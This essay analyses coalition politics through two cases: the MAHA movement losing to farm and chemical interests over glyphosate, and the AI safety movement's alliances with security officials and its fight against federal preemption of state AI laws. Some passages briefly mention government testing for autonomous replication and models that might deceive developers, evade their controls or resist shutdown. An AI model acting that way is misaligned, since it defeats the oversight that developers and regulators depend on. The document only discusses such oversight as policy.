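Scientists and regulators disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA rejects that finding and considers glyphosate safe when people use it correctly. In March 2026 a group of doctors and scientists said it can cause cancer and called for urgent action. The German company Bayer, which makes the best-known glyphosate weedkiller, Roundup, disputes this and cites approvals by American and European regulators. The disagreement is partly due to the World Health Organization assessing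 whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, while regulators estimate the danger at the doses people actually receive.

Kennedy's commission published its first report in May 2025. It named glyphosate among the chemicals that might affect children's health, and farm groups objected. The commission's strategy, published that September, proposed no new limits on pesticides. In December the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to take up Bayer's appeal in a case about cancer warnings on Roundup.

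Trump signed the glyphosate order, *Executive Order 14387* (Federal Register, 2026), on February 18, 2026. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The order covers the weedkiller glyphosate and elemental phosphorus, which is used to make both glyphosate and incendiary weapons. The agriculture secretary can now require companies to fill orders for these products before other orders, and can decide who gets the materials. Kennedy supported the executive order as a measure for national defence and the food supply.

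### What the order shields

Press accounts differ on how far the order protects Bayer from lawsuits. Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) quotes a report that the order "grants legal immunity to domestic producers that comply with federal directives". Michigan Public referred more loosely to steps to increase production and protect Roundup's manufacturer from liability. That description was true of the administration's actions as a whole, but it could easily lead readers to conclude that the order itself blocked the cancer suits.

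The order confers "all immunity provided for in section 707" of the Defense Production Act, which protects people from damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act. For example, if a company delivered late to a private customer because the government had put another buyer first, the customer could not collect damages for the delay.

A cancer patient's suit over a missing warning concerns what a company put on its label, often many years ago. The order mentions neither cancer nor warnings. Bayer could argue that the immunity extends to such suits, because section 707 also covers acts that result indirectly from compliance, but an order signed in 2026 seems unlikely to cover bottles sold before then. Two months after the order was signed, the administration was still asking the Supreme Court to protect Bayer on other grounds.

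Another clause bars the agriculture secretary from issuing any rule under the order that would endanger the "corporate viability" of a domestic producer. The clause doesn't by itself stop anyone from suing. According to the order, the United States has only one producer of glyphosate, so the clause protects a single company.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

The case before the Court, Monsanto v. Durnell, began when a Missouri man sued over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup. Bayer took on tens of thousands of similar claims when it bought Monsanto, Roundup's original maker. On April 27 the government's lawyer argued on Bayer's side while MAHA activists protested outside at a rally called People Versus Poison. The justices seemed divided that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026).

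The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by 7 votes to 2 on June 25. It held that federal pesticide law overrides a state failure-to-warn claim when the EPA has approved a product's label without requiring a cancer warning, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a dissent that this left Durnell "without a remedy for the significant harms he has suffered", as quoted in NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

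Bayer might well have won without the administration's help, so the movement can't blame the whole defeat on its allies. Two justices appointed by Democratic presidents, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, joined the majority, and Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, joined the dissent. But the administration had chosen to help, and activists who had campaigned for Trump could hardly have missed that.

### How farming and chemical firms outbid the newcomer

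When two members of a coalition want opposite things, their leader can compare what each contributes and could withdraw. A newcomer may lose this comparison even if it is free to leave, because an older, richer ally has more to offer. This is outbidding, even if no one makes an explicit offer.

Farmers were an established part of Trump's coalition, and by early 2026 they already had reasons to complain. Tariffs had raised the price of machinery, and the war with Iran had raised the price of fuel and fertiliser. A dozen farm groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation, filed a brief supporting Bayer that called glyphosate "indispensable to U.S. crop production". Brian Reisinger, a rural policy consultant, told Michigan Public that farmers could change their methods but that most small and medium-sized farms lacked the time and money to do so quickly.

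The chemical industry had another kind of leverage. The order treats an end to domestic production as a grave threat to national security, and Bayer, the only domestic producer, could end it by leaving the business, whether or not it ever said so to the White House. MAHA's activists could threaten to stay home in November, which would hurt the Republican Party but wouldn't cut off farmers' supply of weedkiller.

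Their demand was also expensive. Ryerson said farmers would need a multibillion-dollar federal investment while they took the risk of giving up some sprays. Food policy journalist Helena Bottemiller Evich reported that many activists had accepted that a full ban was out of reach and asked for stricter limits instead, especially close to harvest. Even this smaller request would have angered some farmers and required new regulation.

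Food companies are rich too, so money alone doesn't explain the outcome. Bottemiller Evich observed that the administration was "very eager to criticize the food industry" but treated farming completely differently, partly because agriculture is so powerful in Congress. Attacking food additives also requires less of Republican farm voters than attacking the chemicals they use.

The evidence for outbidding is circumstantial, though. Under administrator Lee Zeldin, the EPA also moved to roll back limits on industrial chemicals in drinking water and weakened protections against mercury and arsenic in the air. An administration this hostile to regulation might have supported Bayer even if no farm group had asked. Some officials may also have believed the military argument, since phosphorus is used in weapons.

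The movement did better in the House of Representatives. The 2026 farm bill contained a clause that would have protected pesticide makers from health-related lawsuits, and on April 30 the House voted to remove it after a MAHA backlash. Only a minority of Republicans voted for removal, Mosbergen notes, so most of the votes came from Democrats. The movement could not combine a few Republicans with the opposition in this way in the executive branch, where the president could decide alone. The victory also mattered much less after June, when the Supreme Court gave the companies similar protection against claims over their labels.

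### A leader who takes office

Kennedy's position explains part of the movement's difficulty. Activists trusted him because he had sued Monsanto over glyphosate. David Murphy, the former finance director of Kennedy's presidential campaign, told Stone that they had thought "this type of stuff wouldn't happen" with Kennedy so close to Trump.

A movement leader who joins a government becomes answerable for its decisions as well as his own. Kennedy could resign, object to the glyphosate order in private, or defend it. If he had resigned, he would have lost control of vaccine and food policy, and if he had opposed the order publicly, he would probably have lost his job. He defended it, which helped Trump in a way no farm group could, because supporters who trusted Kennedy but knew little about glyphosate could now assume the order was acceptable.

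Kennedy's cabinet post also deprived the movement of its most credible threat to leave the coalition. He had brought his voters to Trump, so he was the person best able to threaten to take them away, but he could not do that while serving under Trump. The activists who protested in April had to make the threat without him.

In Selznick's terms, Kennedy was co-opted in two ways. He had real power over vaccines, but on pesticides he had a public role and a share of the blame without control of the agencies that made the decisions. When a congressman pressed him in April about the administration's record on pesticides and mercury, he replied, "It's not my agency." The answer was accurate but weak, coming from the head of the MAHA commission.

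Kennedy may have thought it worthwhile to give way on pesticides in order to stay in office. If he cared most about vaccines, that was a reasonable choice, and some of his followers would have agreed. Nobody outside the government knows how hard he argued against the order in private. But the activists who cared most about pesticides had no say in his decision.

Calley Means, one of Kennedy's top aides, left the administration on October 22, 2026, reportedly in part because he thought it was neglecting the movement's priorities. After the election, he accused senior White House officials on Joe Rogan's podcast of letting corporate interests undermine MAHA's goals. He could hardly have said this while he worked for them, but he said it too late to affect the vote. Kennedy stayed in the administration and, also after the election, praised Stephen Miller, the incoming White House chief of staff,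 as its strongest MAHA supporter "next to me".

### How much supporters cared about pesticides

KFF's April poll suggests that glyphosate matters less to MAHA voters than Ryerson claimed in telling Michigan Public that its importance to them "can't be overstated". When MAHA voters chose the federal government's most important health priority, 42 per cent picked lower health costs, 21 per cent picked limits on food additives, and 10 per cent picked a review of vaccine safety. Another 8 per cent chose pesticides, and the same share chose corporate influence on food policy.

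The sample had only about 500 MAHA supporters, according to Bangor Daily News (2026), so the 8 per cent represents about 40 people at most. The question also made people choose one thing. When they could name several, half of MAHA voters called restricting pesticides a top priority, and one in ten or fewer opposed it or thought it unimportant.

If the 8 per cent figure is right, voters who put pesticides first made up about 3.4 per cent of registered voters, since MAHA supporters were 43 per cent of registered voters in the same poll. By the arithmetic that applied to the Anti-Saloon League, a bloc of that size could reverse any result with a margin under 6.8 points if all its members had supported the winner and then switched. Most would not switch. Some already vote Democratic, and a voter can put pesticides first among health issues while caring far more about the price of food. Still,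 a White House facing close elections had some reason to worry about losing them.

The wider public was sympathetic. In a KFF poll, 64 per cent of adults said the government regulates farm pesticides too little, but the figure fell to 52 per cent when interviewers mentioned that more regulation could raise food prices. Farm groups could therefore weaken public support by arguing that regulation would make food more expensive.

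### How the White House tried to win activists back

Trump and cabinet officials met Ryerson and other MAHA figures at the White House in April. The podcast host Alex Clark Voetberg warned that many of her listeners had vowed not to vote in the midterms unless Republicans acted. Ryerson left hopeful that the administration could still correct its course.

That month the EPA added microplastics and pharmaceuticals to its list of possible drinking-water contaminants, and Zeldin and Kennedy announced this together as part of a "landmark set of actions". The listing may lead to research or regulation but requires neither. Chris Frey, who worked at the EPA under President Biden, told Stone that the list is "the waiting room where contaminants go to be ignored". The listing looks like dilution, although the agency had to update the list every five years anyway. Alexandra Muñoz, a toxicologist who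 works with MAHA activists, dismissed such announcements as "PR stunts".

Jeff Grappone, a Republican strategist, defended the administration's record by arguing that Trump had put MAHA's issues on the national agenda for the first time and that no movement gets everything it wants in its first year. This defence is reasonable on food policy, where the government was moving towards the movement's goals, but weaker on glyphosate, where it was moving away from them.

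The reassurance convinced fewer people than the White House probably hoped. In a Politico poll that spring, 47 per cent of MAHA supporters said the administration had not done enough to make America healthy again. Political Wire's *Some MAHA Voters Question Their GOP Ties* (2026) reports a later survey of rural voters by KFF and the Associated Press. Nearly 70 per cent of the MAHA supporters in that survey thought the administration's policies had either harmed the health of people in their area or made no difference, though the figure does not separate the two complaints.

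### The vote in November 2026

Republicans wanted MAHA to bring them votes, but a $100 million plan to make it a turnout operation for the party ended in cancelled rallies and unfunded candidates, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *MAHA Tried to Become a GOP Voting Bloc. The Midterms Ended That* (2026). Had the plan worked, it could have become a case of expendable use, with health activists canvassing for a party whose president had just protected glyphosate.

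Most of the candidates whom MAHA groups endorsed lost. Two days after the vote, Hooper and Gardner counted 21 endorsed candidates in federal races, of whom 11 had lost, 6 had won and 4 were still waiting for results. All six winners had easy races. The most prominent loser was Zach Lahn, an Iowa farmer who ran for governor on his opposition to pesticides, with Kennedy's support and more than $1 million from the political committee MAHA Action. But Republicans lost almost everywhere that day, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought of the movement.

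Activists claimed that their supporters had punished the party. Clark Voetberg wrote on election night that "MAHA moms stayed home". Zen Honeycutt, who leads Moms Across America, also thought many people had stayed home because Trump broke his promises. Her group's political arm had carried out its threat to support some Democrats. It endorsed ten, and nine won, although one was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was very unlikely to lose her New York seat. It also endorsed dozens of Republicans and independents.

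There is little evidence of a large revolt. Mosbergen reports that nobody yet knows how many MAHA voters switched or stayed home, or whether they changed any result. The political scientists Brehm and Motta write that most MAHA supporters continued to vote Republican, but give no figure. In one poll after the election, just over half of MAHA supporters said the administration had improved Americans' health. The exit polls reported by CBS News (2026) suggest that the economy was the main reason for the Republican defeat, and Ryerson herself said MAHA supporters were also worried about prices and the Iran war.

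Lurie thinks the movement is so large that even a fraction of its supporters could have been decisive, but the same is true of almost any group with tens of millions of members. The president of MAHA Action told tdefender, in *Midterm Voters Deliver Mix of Wins, Losses to MAHA, Health Freedom Movements*, that exit polls put MAHA supporters at 30 per cent of voters. KFF had found 43 per cent in April. Some supporters may have stayed at home, but the gap might also come from a different question or from people who no longer used the label.

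MAHA supporters who stayed home hurt their own cause, as did any abortion opponents who abstained. Roger Marshall, the Kansas Republican who founded the Senate's MAHA caucus, lost his seat.

MAHA's pesticide campaigners have another party willing to compete for them, unlike the abortion opponents who fit Frymer's idea of electoral capture. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, filed a brief against Bayer, and in September House Democrats listed "reclaiming MAHA" among their health aims. The vaccine sceptics have no such alternative. Several of the Democrats who won in November campaigned for vaccines, and Annie Andrews, a paediatrician who took a Senate seat in South Carolina, wants to impeach Kennedy. Honeycutt hopes the Democrats will act on pesticides and "leave the vaccine issue to Kennedy".

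## AI safety and its national-security allies, 2022–2026

The AI safety movement had expertise to offer its first allies in government but, unlike MAHA, no bloc of voters. Between 2022 and 2024 some of its members worked with President Joe Biden's administration, and with officials worried about China, on limits on chip sales, an executive order and a government institute to test AI models. Donald Trump then revoked the order, renamed the institute and let China buy better chips. In 2026 his security officials took control of much of the testing and stopped the institute from publishing its results.

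The movement had ties to security experts before Biden took office. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studied China's AI industry and its dependence on foreign chips. Several of the centre's researchers later joined the Biden administration.

### Three shared projects

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, without a licence. Officials wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes and preserve America's lead. Many safety advocates supported the rules because training the largest models takes thousands of these chips, so a government that controls the supply can slow a rival's developers, or later use that control to enforce a treaty. As with the Populists' demand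 for free silver, people could support the rules without agreeing on their purpose. That disagreement would matter if America gained a comfortable lead, since officials might want to extend it and advocates might want to use it to develop AI more cautiously.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which Trump later used to protect glyphosate. According to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*, the order worked without a new law from Congress. Federal agencies turned it into guidelines for their sectors, and these reached private companies through the safety requirements in government contracts.

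A few days after the order, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute at a summit in England. Britain had already announced its own. According to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on these institutes, the tests that companies agreed to mainly concerned national security. They covered biological and chemical weapons, nuclear material and cyberattacks, as well as autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself without human help. In 2024 the U.S. institute reached agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and with Anthropic, a rival developer that supports regulation and employs many people from the safety movement.

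### New names for much the same tests

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he took office in January 2025. He could do this alone because Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, and no Republican there had ever voted for it.

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute the following month. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the American center's stated mission changed from advancing "the science of AI safety" to work that would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security".

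The testing changed much less. The centre's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (EIN Presswire), reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's core function, testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, had stayed largely the same.

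An agency's own announcement is poor evidence of how good its tests are, and CAISI revealed little about its methods. But the announcement shows that the centre also served the competition with China. The agreements were meant to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition", and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Officials can use such assessments both to identify dangers and to see which country is ahead.

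### Security officials take control

The work itself changed in 2026, about a year after the name. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking. It had "spooked the national security apparatus", the journalist Tina Nguyen wrote in a passage quoted in The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners get it, though developers can refuse.

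Soon afterwards, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing internally. That month Trump also directed the FBI and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

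By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more money and attention, while others feared the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

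Safety advocates could see some of this as progress. Mike Masnick of TechDirt called the plan for the June order more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's approach, although the order Trump signed a few weeks later was voluntary. But outside researchers can't check or learn from a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. When a nonprofit went to court for records about the testing framework, the administration agreed to a deal and then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

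The benchmark also covers only part of what the movement fears. A model that could deceive its developers or resist shutdown would cross the threshold only if it were also good at hacking.

### Whether the officials steered the advocates

Critics of the alliance think the advocates' own argument did much of the damage. To get officials' attention, advocates told them that AI might soon be powerful enough to endanger everyone. An official could fully accept this warning and conclude that America must build such AI before China does.

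A reader commenting on the blog of the AI policy writer Anton Leicht pointed to a precedent from the 1950s, when some American scientists campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests. According to a historical account the reader quoted, the scientists acted from moral concern but found they had to "uphold, rather than question, the nuclear deterrent" to influence policy. Other scientists with equally good credentials then disputed their claims before Congress, which weakened the treaty and the public's trust in scientists as neutral experts.

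Trump's officials talk about AI as a race. When the Associated Press asked about the testing centre in November, the White House answered that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI", meaning super intelligence. But officials can use a movement's argument for their own ends without steering the movement.

By late 2025 advocates could no longer gain much by pleasing these allies. Leicht described the national-security community as atrophied and far out of favour with the administration. Yet he found that when he pressed thoughtful people in AI policy on why they disliked Trump's technology advisers, the conversation ended up at the decision to sell China the H20 chip. People who had supported the chip controls only to please Biden's officials would have had little reason to keep caring. Their continued concern suggests that they believed in the controls, though they would also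 have kept caring if they had absorbed the officials' view of China years before.

The evidence that officials steered the institute is stronger. Its founders combined tests for weapons with a test for autonomous replication and gave the job to a civilian agency that could publish what it found. Security agencies have since taken the lead, with a secret benchmark for hacking. The advocates could not prevent this because Congress never gave the institute a permanent legal basis.

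### Inherited enemies

An ally's opponents can become the movement's opponents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, became the best known of these. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was using regulation to hold back its competitors. According to Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the core of the charge is that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic.

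Sacks also made the link with Biden explicit by attacking Anthropic for hiring the "Biden AI team", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. He did so after the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden's officials had planned to limit the industry to two or three companies under government control. People who believed Andreessen could see any safety rule as part of that plan.

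Anthropic tried to show that it wasn't partisan. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI. Hoffman, who defended the company that week, is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably didn't help its case with Republicans.

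The hostility extended to the testing centre in April 2026, when the White House forced out its director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The movement had wanted this agency more than any other, and it lost a director there who understood its concerns.

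Ties to Biden explain only part of this. Sacks's October complaint was about state AI laws, which he blamed on Anthropic and which the administration wanted federal law to override. Burns lost his job during a newer dispute. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic would probably have had that dispute no matter who was president in 2023.

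OpenAI's case suggests that a record of working with Biden was not enough to make a company a target. OpenAI too had worked with Biden's institute since 2024, and in June 2026 it was urging Trump's officials to preserve CAISI's power, yet it did not suffer in the same way. Sacks did attack it in July, but for supposedly trying to shut out cheap Chinese competitors.

Leicht thinks Sacks chose to attack safety advocates partly because doing so carried little political risk. Republican senators cared about jobs and children's safety, so attacking people who raised those issues would have started a fight inside the party, but none of the senators had made AI safety a cause. Leicht also blames some "hasty political alignments" by the movement. In his view, working with the Democrats hurt the movement mainly by leaving it with too few Republican allies to protect it.

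The political damage spread to groups that had made no such alliance. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues that safety organisations share so many funders, staff and opinions that outsiders treat them as one body, so any group's political mistake hurts them all. His examples include Senator Ted Cruz's portrayal of GovAI, a British research centre, as a foreign agent. Leicht would prefer a movement whose groups openly disagree and include some that are plainly Republican. He says that founding a pro-Trump AI safety group in 2023 "doesn't look too bad" in hindsight.

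### Whether anything else would have worked

Defenders of the alliance can point out that officials were able to act on advanced AI when Congress was passing no laws on it. The testing centre they created gave the government access to unreleased models from five leading developers, and it kept operating for more than a year under Trump, who had campaigned against Biden's approach. The alliance also left some common ground between the parties. In a joint New York Times article, Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, called for tighter chip controls and mandatory audits of developers' safety claims.

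The government would probably have started testing AI models even without the alliance, though it might have done so later and with less practice. Trump's security officials built their own system within months after a model frightened them.

Advocates deserve still less of the credit or blame for the chip rules. Pirate Wires credits the first Trump administration with starting the push on chips and AI, before ChatGPT made AI famous. Officials worried about China's army had enough reason to restrict its access to chips without any theory of runaway AI.

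The partial reopening of chip sales also had its own causes. In 2025 Trump let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H20 and later the more powerful H200, while saying its newest chips would stay off limits. Leicht points to Nvidia's size, its importance to American growth and its chief executive's access to top politicians. He doubts that different advisers would have restored the H20 ban. Nvidia had more to offer politicians than the advocates did, much as the farming and chemical firms had more to offer than MAHA.

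Governments that had no part in the American quarrel also began to talk less about danger. According to an article in Lawfare, the 2023 code of conduct from the G7, a group of large democracies, focused on reducing risks, but by 2024 the group's documents gave much more attention to the benefits of AI. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did. Its Labour government had no reason to punish Biden's friends, though ministers may have wanted to please Trump. The columnist Parmy Olson has since described the renamed institute as "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world".

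## The alliance against federal limits on state AI laws, 2025–2026

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. AI safety groups opposed the ban alongside unions, child-safety groups, state officials and populist conservatives, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. This alliance had the voter support and Republican allies that the movement had lacked when it worked with Biden's officials. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a much narrower limit on state laws, along with federal safety rules for the largest AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the leading safety groups in Washington, ran advertisements against Trahan.

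### The ten-year ban

Most new AI law was coming from the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Technology companies wanted one national standard instead. Their trade group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

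Republicans put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Such decision systems could include software that screens job applicants or tenants, so the ban reached far beyond the models that worry safety groups. It set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Action Network petition *Urge Your Senators to OPPOSE the Ban on State AI Regulation* objected that the ban would undo protections against data brokers, facial recognition and algorithmic discrimination.

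The alliance's members wanted to save different laws. Safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most powerful models, since Congress had not done so. Unions wanted protection for workers whom employers might manage or replace with software. Child-safety groups cared about chatbots and social media. A later letter published by Tech Oversight (2026) named a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography and the "Kids Code" laws, which require companies to design products with children's safety in mind. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers, and populist conservatives distrusted the technology companies.

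None of these groups could have stopped the ban alone. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed at least four Republicans to remove the ban. Populist conservatives and Republican state officials came closest to a veto because they had influence with Republican senators. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's online safety and for musicians' rights over their own voices, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then abandoned the compromise. Safety groups supplied arguments and staff, but the Senate would probably have removed the ban without them.

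Senators disliked preemption less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Once a few Republicans turned against the ban, it was sure to fail, and their colleagues had little to gain from voting for it.

### Preemption without Congress

Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill later in 2025 and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress. His December 11, 2025 order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". The governors who objected included Republicans Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, according to *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order* (2025), from Senator Mike Moore's office. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome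 national standard".

A president can't repeal state laws, but his officials can press state legislators not to pass them. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Opposing the White House on AI did not stop Fiefia from then beating a sitting senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

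Colorado weakened its law in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The alliance was strong when Congress had to vote, but much weaker when officials could act by writing a letter or joining a lawsuit. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement had the same difficulty with the weedkiller glyphosate.

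### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Safety advocates tried to make the alliance more lasting. In January 2026 about 90 political and civic leaders met in New Orleans to write the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, promoted the declaration. Its signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Progressive Democrats of America, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

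The declaration's priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A union official could read the first as a demand that people keep their jobs, and a safety researcher as a demand that people be able to shut a model down. The Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. It also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, finding that the public ranked human extinction last among its worries about AI. The declaration looks like a conflationary alliance, although its members' differences are public and some members probably knew that others read the priorities differently.

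Critics on the right accuse safety donors of astroturfing, or manufacturing the movement's conservative support. The fullest version of the charge is The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which is openly hostile and treats AI safety as a cover for censorship. It concerns Humans First, which describes itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. The article alleges that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, set up the group without advertising where they worked. It says they then recruited Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, as a co-founder.

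The article includes no reply from Humans First or the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute's spokesman, Ben Cumming, has described Bannon, Beck and the left-wing signatories as "fighting for the same thing", though he was not responding to this charge.

If the article's facts are right, safety advocates built an organisation and recruited a conservative to help front it, but that doesn't show they invented conservative opinion. The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's distrust of AI may be genuine and says the organisers "harvested" such views rather than creating them. Conservatives had also helped defeat the ten-year ban before the declaration existed. But hiding an organiser's employer, if that happened, would be a needless risk, because conservatives who found out might start to doubt the allies who really agreed with them.

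### What the June draft offered

Trahan had called the ten-year ban "morally bankrupt". On June 4, 2026, she and Obernolte published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years. States could still regulate how companies offered and used AI, and enforce general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights.

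In exchange, the draft would have put much of the states' frontier safety law into federal law. The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and have a licensed outside auditor judge every six months whether their precautions were adequate. The draft would also have given the federal testing centre the legal basis it lacked.

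The Future of Privacy Forum compares these rules with the laws of California and New York and with an Illinois bill that was still awaiting the governor's signature in June.

| Subject | June draft | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
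| A model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls | Not a reportable incident | A reportable incident |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |

The audits were a large gain, but leaving out deception was a serious gap for a movement that fears models will deceive the people who control them. Because these state laws already covered the big developers, the draft's value to safety groups was only the difference between the two columns, minus the value of any stronger laws the states might have passed in the next three years.

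The other laws at stake had less to do with catastrophe. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two California laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which matters to artists and writers, and parts of the other deal with watermarks on AI-generated content.

The effect on child-safety laws was uncertain. A rule requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably have survived, because it concerns how a company offers its product. A rule requiring developers to test a model's answers about suicide before release might not have, because a court could treat the testing as part of development.

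### The campaign against Trahan

ARI's president is Brad Carson, a former congressman from Oklahoma, and the group has ties to Public First, a network of super PACs. In May, ARI joined Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others in a petition asking Trahan not to support preemption. The petition had more than 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. ARI's advertisements began on the Monday before the draft came out, so it was campaigning against a text the public had not seen. However, the press had reported in mid-May that the talks might block laws in California and New York.

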